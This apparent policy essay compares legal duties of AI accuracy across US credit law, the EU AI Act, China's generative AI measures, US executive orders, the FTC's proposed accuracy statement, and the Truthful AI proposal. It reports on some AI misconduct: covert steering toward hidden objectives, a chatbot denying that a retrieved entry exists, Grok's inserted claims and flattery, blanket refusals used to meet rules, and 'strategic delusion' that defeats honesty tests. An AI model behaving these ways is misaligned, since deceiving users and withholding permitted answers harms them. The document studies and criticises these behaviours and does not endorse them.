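*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a report that was technically correct but misleading. TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, sold lenders a service that compared a customer's name with a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. It compared only first and last names, not details such as birth dates. In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his report said his name matched one on the list. The names matched, but he was not the person listed. A jury found that TransUnion had willfully failed to follow reasonable procedures.

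TransUnion argued at the US Supreme Court that its alerts were misleading but not literally false, because they identified only potential matches. The Court answered that being labeled a "potential terrorist" harms a person in much the same way as being labeled a terrorist, and that this harm was enough to allow a lawsuit. The same reasoning would apply if a chatbot wrote that a rental applicant "may have" committed a murder, since a landlord who read it might still reject the applicant.

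The Court did limit who could recover damages for TransUnion's poor procedures. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people, but TransUnion had sent alerts to potential creditors about only 1,853 of them during the period in question. The other 6,332 had misleading alerts in TransUnion's internal files but could not recover damages because no creditor had seen them. This ruling is almost the opposite of noyb's position on internal data, and it would make it much harder to sue over what a model might write about someone than over what it has written to a lender.

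The duty is workable mainly because an agency keeps a file on each person. Everyone can see which entry is in dispute and who supplied it, and a bank's ledger or a court record can usually show whether it is correct. After a correction, the next report draws on the corrected file. Reports still contain errors, however. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, correcting them moved about 5% of participants into a better credit-risk category.

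Most of this doesn't carry over to open-ended conversation. A chatbot's answer about Holmen may have no underlying entry to correct and no supplier to ask, and the next user may word the question differently. Holmen learned of the falsehood only because he asked about himself. If a landlord had asked and then rejected him without saying why, he might never have found out. Models also answer questions about wars, recipes and ferry times, where no agency keeps an agreed file and often no particular person has a reason to dispute the answer.

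The duty could apply to a chatbot that reads from a defined record. If a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer that her file lists a penicillin allergy, she can ask to see the file, the pharmacist can check with her doctor, and the pharmacy can correct the entry. Testers can then check whether the chatbot reports the corrected entry. This procedure would not work for the chatbot's general remarks about allergies, because those do not come from her file.

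The Act doesn't oblige an agency to collect every fact about someone, so a person with few entries usually cannot demand a fuller report. Deleting an entry that nobody can verify is often fair, since an unproven debt can keep someone from getting a home. But an omission can also harm someone, because if the agency deletes the record of a loan she repaid on time, a lender loses evidence that she is reliable.

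### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and migration control, as well as AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and some medical devices. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because it runs on a language model, and the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models contain no equivalent accuracy requirement.

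The same software can therefore fall under Article 15 for one customer but not for another. The high-risk list includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, so Article 15 would normally cover a legal research tool if its provider intended it for that use. It usually would not cover the same tool if the provider offered it only to law firms. The city's ferry assistant is outside the rule, although its errors can strand people. The pharmacy's chatbot could fall under the rule if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

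The Act sets no minimum accuracy score, so a provider cannot calculate the appropriate level of accuracy from its text alone. One of its recitals links that level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. A tool that helps doctors detect cancer would therefore need stronger results than one that sorts routine applications, and the appropriate level can rise as competing systems improve.

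The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. But the choice of metric can hide serious failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 job applicants are suitable. If a tool rejects all of them, it is correct in 950 cases, and its provider can claim 95% accuracy even though the tool found no suitable applicants. An employer also needs to know what share of the suitable applicants the tool finds.

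Article 15 also does not specify whether to calculate accuracy over all questions or only those the system answered. Declining difficult questions can raise the second figure. Reporting the share of questions answered alongside the accuracy would reveal this, but the article does not expressly require it.

Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organizations, to write them. A system that follows the relevant standard will be legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

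Work on the standards has been slow. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exception, they can publish a draft without the usual final vote if it gets a positive result in a consultation of national members and stakeholders, and leave the comments for the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to follow a first edition with weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

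The comment period for prEN 18229-2, the draft standard on accuracy and robustness, closed on January 6, 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute, ISS. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286, a standard on quality management for the AI Act, as already published in 2026. EN 18286 covers how a company organizes its compliance work, so the provider of a legal research tool cannot use it to decide how to count a refusal.

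The delays also pushed back the law's timetable. The high-risk rules were generally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 of that year, according to Cooley, and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they will now apply from December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Article 15 therefore does not yet bind providers of either kind of system.

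Once it does, authorities will be able to order a provider to repair or withdraw a system that does not comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A job applicant rejected by an inaccurate tool can complain to an authority, but the Act gives her no right to compensation, so she would have to seek it under another law. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. If a developer replaces the model underlying such a system every few months, whether the system must comply may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

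## What happened when governments wrote truthfulness into AI rules?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and leaves the details to others. China and the United States have used stronger words, asking for output that is "true" or "truthful". So far, none of these words has made a single false answer a violation. The final texts, or the documents that apply them, turned these words into duties about a company's efforts, paperwork or promises to customers.

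### China's draft and final measures

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures for generative AI services. Article 4 of the draft required generated content to be "true and accurate". Any false answer would have breached this requirement, however careful the provider had been. No provider could have complied, because every language model makes some errors.

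That July, the regulator and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Article 4 now requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. Other duties changed in the same way.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
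| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Banned falsehoods | "False information" | "False and harmful information" that other laws prohibit |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| After a violation | Filter the content and prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Promptly stop the output, fix the problem, for example by retraining, and report it |
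| Serious cases that no other law covers | Suspension or closure of the service, and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan | Suspension of the service |

The final wording is much easier to comply with, but it does not set a required level of accuracy. A provider that cuts its error rate from 30% to 25% has improved accuracy, but the measures do not specify whether that is enough.

Accuracy is also one of several duties in Article 4. The article begins by requiring providers to uphold "core socialist values", and it bans content that endangers national security or harms the country's image. A provider would be more likely to get into trouble if its model accurately described the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square than if the model declined to discuss them.

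In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee set limits on refusals in a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. Providers had to keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a model that declined everything would fail. The second set had to include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider could not block those subjects entirely.

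The document also listed 31 risks that providers had to test for. Most concerned politics, discrimination or people's rights, but two applied to services with high safety needs, such as medical information. These were content that seriously contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream views, and content that contains no serious error but doesn't help the user. The second is unusual because it treats evasiveness itself as a failure. The "mainstream views" test is less useful, since a correct but unpopular answer would count as an error.

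### "Truthful" as a condition of sale

The United States first used the word "truthful" in AI rules on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The order cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers in pictures, and another that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups.

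The order has two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis. Models must also "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

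The order limits "truthful" to requests for facts and analysis, which sensibly leaves out fiction. But "analysis" includes many disputed questions. An official might ask a model how much a tariff raised the price of steel, and economists could give several defensible answers. The order names no reference source for choosing among them.

"Objectivity" is harder to interpret. It could mean that a model should follow the evidence, which adds little to "truthful", or that it should not favor a side, which repeats the second principle. "Prioritize" implies that accuracy should outrank something else, but the order gives no ranking. A model can still be wrong when its developer put accuracy first, so a false answer alone would not prove that the developer had the wrong priorities.

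The duty to acknowledge uncertainty depends on the state of the evidence, not on how confident the model is. Suppose the city's ferry assistant has no timetable and guesses that the last boat leaves at 22:00. The ferry company publishes complete, reliable information about the departure, so this part of the principle does not require the assistant to admit that it is guessing. Tests of calibration would therefore miss part of what the order requires. A tester would need questions on which the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

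Somebody would have to choose those questions, and official sources can disagree about the answers. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) give the example of vaccines and autism. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 primary studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now calls that conclusion "not an evidence-based claim". The research supports the committee, but an official who relied on the US agency could mark down a model that plainly said vaccines do not cause autism for failing to acknowledge uncertainty.

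The first principle does not require a model to answer, so a model could comply by always refusing. Always replying "the evidence is incomplete" would not comply, because the evidence is often complete. The second principle might cover a refusal that favors one side, like the one about images of white people, but it does not cover a model that refuses everyone equally.

### What vendors have to supply

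The White House budget office turned these principles into purchasing instructions in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The office told agencies to require compliance with the principles in every new contract for a language model. Agencies should also amend existing contracts to add this requirement where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office renews it, and it does not apply to national security systems.

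Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary that usually covers training, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

None of the four is a test of whether the model's answers are truthful. A model card may include accuracy scores, but the memo sets no minimum score and does not specify which tests to report. A vendor could comply with this part of the memo using documents it already publishes and an email address for complaints.

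An agency that needs more assurance can request the instructions that tell the model how to respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It can ask what the developer did in training to affect factuality and grounding, which outputs the developer's filters block, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. It can also ask for test results that compare the model's answers to straightforward and ambiguous questions, or to prompts that differ only in political slant.

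These requests would produce useful evidence. If a developer instructs a model to present one side of a scientific dispute as settled, an official can see that in the instructions without deciding which side is right. But agencies often buy models through resellers, who may not have this information. Vought tells agencies to take this into account and, where practicable, to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces.

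Under the memo, a breach depends on how the vendor responds to a complaint. Agencies are to make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which supports ending the contract if the vendor refuses to correct an identified case of noncompliance. Suppose a federal health agency's chatbot gives a false answer about two medicines, an employee reports it, and the vendor adjusts the model. The answer was untruthful, but the memo's stated ground for termination does not apply because the vendor did not refuse to correct the problem.

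Calling a requirement material also matters under the False Claims Act, because a company that knowingly lies about something material to a government payment can owe three times the government's loss. A vendor would run that risk by falsifying its test results, but not by selling a model that sometimes makes mistakes.

The memo does not explain how an official should identify noncompliance. It specifies no error rate, reference source or independent reviewer, so the agency that bought the model decides whether an answer was truthful. That is less troubling than India's attempt to let a government unit judge what citizens post, because a customer can usually choose what it pays for. Even the three advocacy groups, who oppose the administration's wider policy, accept that the procurement order may well be constitutional. The risk is that vendors with government contracts will give their other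 customers the same politically cautious model.

### How the Energy Department applied the memo

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, followed on May 8 and took effect immediately. It applies when AI is a predominant part of what the department is buying. For now it excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories, so much of the department's scientific work is exempt.

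The letter is much more specific about testing than the memo. A solicitation should state the system's intended use and limits, and minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance. Vendors must submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. A system must pass tests for accuracy, bias, security and robustness before staff use it, and monitoring continues afterward. The letter also calls for independent testing, including pairs of prompts that reveal political bias and checks on how the system handles ambiguity. If a vendor violates the contract's requirements, the department can end the contract.

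The letter comes closer to a compliance standard than the order does. If the department buys a tool to summarize safety inspections, the contract could allow no more than 2% of summaries to contradict the inspection report. Both sides would know the reference source and the limit before the work began, and nobody would need to define truth in general. But the letter leaves the numbers to be set for each purchase and gives no rule for counting refusals. A tool that refused all but the simplest reports could easily meet a 2% limit unless the contract also required it to summarize the rest.

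The department's definition of bias may also confuse vendors. The letter defines bias as systematic prejudice or unfairness in outcomes and refers to the government's obligation to serve all citizens "equitably", but the executive order behind the letter treats efforts to promote diversity and equity as a main source of distortion. A vendor that adjusts a model to treat two groups more equally could follow the letter's definition and still, in another official's view, violate the principle of ideological neutrality.

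### "Truthful outputs" and Colorado's law

The administration then extended the idea from federal purchases to the whole market. On December 11, 2025, the day the budget office issued its memo, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the FTC's chairman to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". It singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that might force models to produce false results.

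Colorado's original act, passed in 2024, required AI companies to guard against discriminatory outcomes in decisions such as hiring and lending. In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case, as PPC Land (2026) reports. Colorado replaced the act in May. The new version requires developers to document their systems and companies that use them to notify the people affected. It also divides responsibility between developers and those companies when someone sues for discrimination under existing law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

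The phrase "truthful outputs" implies that a model's output was true before the state interfered. That makes sense if a state orders a chatbot to give the wrong date for a battle, but it fits poorly with the systems Colorado regulates, which mostly score, rank or select people.

Suppose a hiring tool learned from managers' past ratings, and those managers rated older applicants 10 points lower than their later work justified. The tool would give 60 points to an older applicant whose work would merit 70. That score is "truthful" only as a prediction of how the managers would have rated her. Raising it to 70 alters the tool's output but predicts her work more accurately.

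An adjustment can also make a tool less accurate. If its scores already predicted job performance equally well for old and young applicants, forcing the two groups' average scores to match could make some predictions worse. So whether a discrimination law reduces accuracy depends on what the tool is supposed to predict and what mistakes it made before the adjustment. The executive order, however, treats any required change as a move away from the truth.

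### The FTC's theory of deception

On July 1, 2026, nearly four months after the order's 90-day deadline, the Federal Trade Commission (2026) announced a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Its commissioners had voted 2-0 to release the proposal for public comment. The statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, and applies the agency's usual test for deception in four steps.

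1. AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to produce the best output possible within the limits of technology and resources. The FTC cites advertisements, including xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude as safe, accurate and secure.
2. Consumers who have heard these promises reasonably expect that no hidden objective distorts the answers. The FTC adds that more than 90% of users do not check what AI tells them.
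3. A company breaks the promise if it steers its system toward an objective that users neither requested nor would expect, and does not tell them. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions.
4. The hidden objective is material, meaning that it would probably affect whether people use or buy the product.

The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC has to prove only that a practice was likely to mislead reasonable people, not that it deceived any particular customer. The company's motive does not matter either, so a developer that secretly steers its model to comply with Colorado's law could be as liable as one that does so out of conviction.

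The FTC's theory concerns what a model is designed to do rather than whether its answers are true. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC does not regard hallucinations (inaccurate answers that the developer did not intend) as violations in themselves when they result from technological limits, although a company may break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur. A company can also lawfully pursue an unexpected objective if it tells users clearly enough. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and the more surprising the objective, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

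The FTC's examples are mostly political, but the reasoning would also cover commercial objectives. The table applies it to the pharmacy's chatbot.

| What the chatbot does | What the pharmacy tells customers | Likely result under the proposed statement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly calls two medicines safe because the model lacks the information | Nothing about its error rate | No violation |
| Makes the same mistake | That it errs less than once in 1,000 answers, which is untrue | Possible violation, because of the claim about errors |
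| Lists the chain's own brand first, though every statement is accurate | Nothing | Possible violation, because of the hidden objective |
| Does the same | A clear notice beside every recommendation | Probably no violation |
| Does the same | One sentence in the terms of service | Possible violation |

The most dangerous answer in the table is also the least likely to break the law. The statement would do little to help the customer who fell ill, but it could address the hidden advertising that a test of factual accuracy misses.

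The exemption for hallucinations depends on distinguishing the technology's limits from the developer's choices. In comments submitted by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia object that hallucinations may eventually become avoidable, and any that remain would then result from design choices. Hallucinations already depend partly on such choices, since Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more often at one reasoning setting than at another.

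The FTC could reply that a developer who accepts more guessing in exchange for more right answers is still pursuing the user's objective. That reply is fair for a general assistant, but it is much weaker if a company knows of an inexpensive way to prevent dangerous errors, leaves it out to keep customers chatting longer, and advertises accuracy. The company would then have put its own aim ahead of the user's, and calling the resulting errors hallucinations should not protect it.

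### Does a trained refusal count as steering?

Developers train models to refuse some requests. A footnote in the FTC's statement exempts refusals to produce content that the Constitution does not protect, as well as limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, objects that the agency does not derive these exceptions from its own theory. Formally, a hidden safety rule frustrates the user's objective just as a hidden political rule does.

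The exemptions are easier to defend based on what consumers expect. The attorneys general point out that many popular AI companies try to prevent their models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and most users would be surprised if they did not. But that argument requires evidence of what consumers expect for each kind of refusal, and it does not obviously cover a pharmacy that blocks every question about drug interactions to avoid lawsuits.

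A chatbot that openly refuses to answer is unlikely to deceive anyone about the answer, because it gives none. The pharmacy might still have a problem if it had advertised the chatbot as an expert on medicines, but the problem would be the false advertisement.

The FTC's theory fits much better when the company also hides the objective it is pursuing. For example, its chatbot might disguise a refusal by denying that the database has an entry it has just retrieved, or present a deliberately incomplete answer as complete.

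A single user also can't easily detect that a model refuses one side's requests and grants the other's. A person who is refused a joke about one party's candidate will not know that the model jokes about the other party's. The FTC could treat that pattern as steering. To avoid that risk, a company could make its model refuse all political jokes or, more seriously, all questions about disputed elections. The statement has no coverage requirement that would prevent this. Sayyed asks the FTC to clarify that refusals consistent with a company's published policies do not violate Section 5. That would protect open refusals, but it would also let companies safely withhold useful answers.

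Companies cannot yet rely on any of these answers. At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. The public comment period had closed on July 31. A final version would explain how the agency intends to enforce existing law, but would not bind companies or courts.

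### Is there an undistorted model to return to?

The attorneys general argue that the FTC starts from a false picture of the technology. A developer chooses the training data, decides which answers to reward and writes instructions for the finished product. Each choice affects the output, so no neutral version of the model exists. In their view, correcting a bias in the training data is part of making a model accurate.

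Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation go further. They accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for a system that diagnoses disease from labeled scans, and that a single fact in a chatbot's answer can be right or wrong. But they call the concept "incoherent" when applied to a language model's overall behavior, just as nobody can say whether a search engine's algorithm is accurate. Both produce one of many possible responses based on a prediction of what the user wants.

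They are right about requests that have no single correct answer. ACT, a trade association for app developers, told the FTC that the "best output" differs between a creative-writing tool and an assistant for children. The FTC concedes that AI systems have several objectives at once, such as brevity, clarity and accuracy, and that consumers often expect this. It also admits in a footnote that it may be difficult to define exactly what counts as bias.

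But "incoherent" is too strong for factual questions, because an audit can measure how often a model's answers agree with a named reference source.

The FTC also has a better reply to the claim that no neutral model exists. It can compare what a company told customers with what the company set out to build, which doesn't require a neutral model. Suppose an internal document instructs engineers to make a model understate the side effects of a sponsor's medicine, while the advertisements promise impartial advice. The FTC could prove deception from the document and the advertisements without knowing how an unbiased model would answer. Most cases will lack such a document, however, and an agency that tried to infer a hidden aim from the outputs alone would need an unbiased baseline to compare them with.

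### What have AI companies promised?

Many comments criticize the first two steps of the theory. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organization that favors light regulation, finds the statement too vague to guide companies because it gives few examples of violations. ICLE also doubts that AI companies have made the promise the FTC describes. OpenAI tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek all warn of errors in their terms. Given these warnings, ICLE, like Sayyed, regards xAI's slogan as ordinary boasting.

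Sayyed adds that the FTC is supposed to prove what consumers understand by an implied claim, for example with a survey, unless the meaning is reasonably clear on its face. Instead, the agency combines slogans from several competing companies into one industry-wide promise. The figure on fact-checking shows that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't establish how they understand the companies' claims, because people who expect a model to balance accuracy against safety and the law might rely on it just as much.

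He also thinks the fourth step is too quick. Since 1983, the FTC's policy has been to be especially cautious about assuming that an implied claim matters to buyers. But the agency now presumes that it does, even where the alleged distortion affects only a few answers on disputed topics.

A weakness in ICLE's argument about warnings is that telling users a system makes mistakes does not disclose that its maker intends some of them. Travelers warned that the ferry assistant's times may be wrong still don't know that it leaves out a rival company's boats. General warnings therefore help a company accused of selling an unreliable chatbot much more than one accused of secretly steering it.

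The critics support action against specific false claims. The FTC has already pursued DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, IntelliVision for claims about the performance of its facial recognition software, and Evolv for claims about its AI weapons scanners. The three advocacy groups, who want the FTC to withdraw the new statement, call this kind of enforcement "meaningful consumer protection work". ICLE and Sayyed also endorse it. In each of these enforcement cases, the FTC could compare an advertising claim with evidence of what the product did, as it did with Workado.

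The groups see a crucial difference in the remedy. A company that makes a false claim normally has to stop making it. Under the proposed statement, a company that once described its product in general terms might have to redesign the product to match the FTC's reading of that description, or display a disclaimer the agency accepts. The FTC could answer that the company can still change its advertising. But if the promise is implicit and the whole industry has supposedly made it, a company cannot easily withdraw it by changing its own advertising.

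### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government control of speech, including much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a man had lied at a public meeting about holding the Medal of Honor. Although his claim could be checked, the US Supreme Court struck down the law that made the lie a crime. Four justices rejected a general First Amendment exception for false statements but recognized narrower ones, such as those for defamation and fraud. This helps explain why Starbuck can sue Google over invented crimes, and why a general ban on false chatbot answers would probably fail.

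*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's speech is protected expression, and that it is "no job for government" to correct a balance of private speech it considers biased. ICLE and the advocacy groups argue that AI developers make similar choices when they select training data and reward some answers over others. The groups imagine the FTC telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer because readers expect the truth.

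The Supreme Court has not decided whether a language model's output receives this protection. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised AI as an open question, because it is unclear whether a person makes the expressive choice when a model selects what to remove. The comparison with newspapers is strongest where a developer deliberately gives its model a point of view, and weaker where a model misstates a drug interaction that nobody at the company considered. But the FTC exempts unintended mistakes and targets deliberate choices, so its theory applies mainly where the constitutional objection is strongest.

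Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That argument would justify a case about a false advertisement, but it would be less convincing if the agency had to read thousands of answers and decide which were ideological before it could call the advertisement false. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, notes that the FTC used similar reasoning in February 2026, when it warned Apple News that its selection of stories might deceive users. The theory could therefore apply to editors as well as chatbots.

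Mandatory disclosure has a constitutional limit too. The government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. A developer's existing instructions to its model might qualify, because publishing them does not require the company to express a new opinion. A notice that the company "prioritizes ideology over accuracy" would not qualify, because the company may sincerely believe its choices make the model more accurate. Sayyed suggests limiting the FTC's disclosures to factual descriptions, which would remove much of this problem.

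The FTC's examples are also a problem because they concern equity, historical injustice and "left-wing ideology", although the theory should apply equally to any hidden objective. The advocacy groups point to Grok, which repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions after one update, and praised Musk extravagantly after another. They report no FTC investigation of either episode. Both incidents fit the theory at least as well as the FTC's hypothetical developer does. If the FTC ignored them while pursuing a company with different politics, it would have trouble convincing a court that its concern was deception.

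### Can the FTC override state law?

Federal law takes precedence over state law when the two conflict, a principle known as preemption. Congress can expressly override state laws, but the FTC accepts that Congress did not do so in the FTC Act. The agency relies instead on implied preemption, which usually requires that a company cannot obey both laws or that the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In its view, a state law that requires a company to deceive customers "obviously" conflicts with Section 5.

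That is true of such a law, but nobody has identified one. ICLE, which shares the FTC's preference for a single national policy, knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5. The advocacy groups note that Colorado's law mainly requires more information, through documentation and notices. The FTC's own disclosure route also undermines the argument. Sayyed explains that a developer can satisfy both governments by adjusting its system to meet Colorado's requirements and telling customers it has done so.

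The obstruction argument is somewhat stronger. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might argue that state laws pressure developers to make many small changes that are hard to disclose fully. A court would want evidence that this happens. It would also have to consider that Congress has let state consumer protection laws operate alongside the FTC Act for decades, and that courts generally presume Congress did not mean to displace them.

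A policy statement is a particularly weak way to override state AI laws. The attorneys general argue that only Congress or the courts can determine that federal law displaces a state's. The advocacy groups cite the Federal Communications Commission, which issued a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and later tried to enforce its principles against the cable company Comcast. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out the commission's order because the commission had not tied it to any power granted by Congress. The FTC could instead begin a formal rulemaking, with hearings and a record of evidence, but the groups doubt that even a formal rule could override state AI laws, because Congress has never clearly given the FTC that authority.

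A narrower version of the FTC's position, that obeying a state law does not excuse a company for misleading its customers, has wide support. If the maker of a hiring tool changes its scores because of Colorado's law but still advertises them as unadjusted predictions, the FTC can bring an ordinary deception case. The company can avoid that case by telling employers what it changed and why, without asking a court to strike down the state law.

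## Which narrower duties could replace a duty of truth?

Governments that asked for "truthful" output left companies to guess which answers would break the rule. Researchers and lawyers have proposed duties that are easier to check. Two of them still cover most of what a chatbot states as fact. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) would prohibit falsehoods that an AI system should have been able to recognize, while Wachter and colleagues would make companies minimize what they call careless speech. Four narrower duties each concern one aspect of an answer: its sources, its agreement with what the model represents as true, its stated confidence, or a complaint the company has already received about it.

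### Falsehoods that a system should have recognized

Evans and colleagues, writing a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, worried less about random mistakes than about systems that choose their statements to achieve something, such as a sale, without regard for truth. Such a system could tell millions of people falsehoods tailored to each of them. Because it is unclear what it would mean for a program to intend to deceive, they wanted a rule based only on what the system stated, regardless of motive. They also decided against a rule based on harm, because tracing a statement's effects is expensive and some victims never learn that they believed something false.

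A simple ban on false statements needed two changes. First, the rule covers statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false", because the people who check an answer often do not know for certain whether it is false. The threshold depends on the subject and on how confident the answer sounds. A claim that is 60% likely to be true could break the rule if a chatbot presents it as certain. Second, a falsehood is negligent only if the AI of the day could feasibly have recognized the risk.

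The test refers to the AI available at the time because a company could otherwise escape liability by using a weak model. Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to apply the test, one of which is to put comparable systems in the same situation. Suppose a sales chatbot claims that the hats it sells block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. The claim was negligent if nearly every similar chatbot would describe the hats more accurately or say that it doesn't know. This comparison fails if one product dominates the market or if every seller has the same reason to let its chatbot exaggerate.

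In the other method, evaluators rate a claim's accuracy from 0 to 1, and so does a group of benchmark AI systems trained to predict such ratings. The claim is negligent if both ratings fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a pharmacy's chatbot has told a customer that two medicines are safe together. The evaluators, who have read a trial published since then, rate the claim 0.1. The claim is negligent if the benchmark systems, using only what was known on the day it was made, rate it 0.2, but an understandable mistake if they rate it 0.8.

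The company that built the system or the one that deployed it could be responsible, depending on which caused the falsehood. Neither is at fault if the falsehood came from a source they had good reason to trust. But a company can't defend itself by withholding information from the system. If the pharmacy should have connected its chatbot to a current drug database but didn't, it is as responsible as if the chatbot had retrieved the data and contradicted it.

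### Why not require honesty instead?

A truthful system, in these terms, states only what is true, while an honest one states only what it believes. Evans and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on honesty alone, though it looks like the fairer requirement because nobody can avoid every mistake. There may be no way to find out what a system believes, and a developer who wanted to avoid the rule could build one that is especially hard to interpret. A product may also combine many systems, and the one that writes the answer could honestly repeat another's mistake, like a company spokesperson whose colleagues have withheld the facts from her.

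The most interesting reason to test chatbots for truthfulness instead of honesty concerns training. If developers reward a sales chatbot both for honesty and for claiming that a vitamin cures colds, it can get both rewards by coming to believe the claim. It would then pass a test of honesty while misleading customers. A test of truthfulness checks the claim against the evidence about colds, so this "strategic delusion" would not help the company.

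### Checks before and after release

Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of evaluation. Certification tests a system before its release, while adjudication examines statements that people report afterward. Each covers a weakness of the other. Certifiers can test thousands of questions, but their questions may not resemble what customers ask, and a system might behave differently with testers than with the public. Adjudicators see real conversations, but only after someone has become suspicious of an answer. The paper also suggests searching a new system's first few hundred conversations for falsehoods, if the users agree.

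Certification is worthless if the company then deploys a different model. The paper's remedy is to audit companies occasionally and revoke the certificate of any that switches models. To limit costs, software would screen most statements and experts would investigate only the uncertain ones.

A count of errors should also give more weight to outright falsehoods than to slight inaccuracies. One formula in the paper scores each claim as (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, where a higher *a* gives severe falsehoods more weight. If *a* is 1, ten claims with an accuracy of 0.9 add up to 1, the same as one complete falsehood. If *a* is 3, they add up to 0.01, a hundredth of a complete falsehood. The formula measures distance from the truth, not harm. Saying that the last ferry leaves at 04:00 is further from the truth than saying it leaves at 22:00, but fewer visitors would believe it.

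The standard would rise as the benchmark systems improved and detected more falsehoods, so mistakes that were once excusable would become negligent. Evans and colleagues would begin leniently so that compliance costs did not drive ordinary uses off the market. For uses in which a falsehood could do great harm, they would set a minimum standard immediately, even if no system could yet meet it.

A rising standard makes planning harder, because an answer that was acceptable last year can become negligent when a competitor releases a new model. It would also give plaintiffs evidence they now lack. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he could not show what a reasonable publisher would have done. Comparable systems' answers to the same request would have been some evidence of that.

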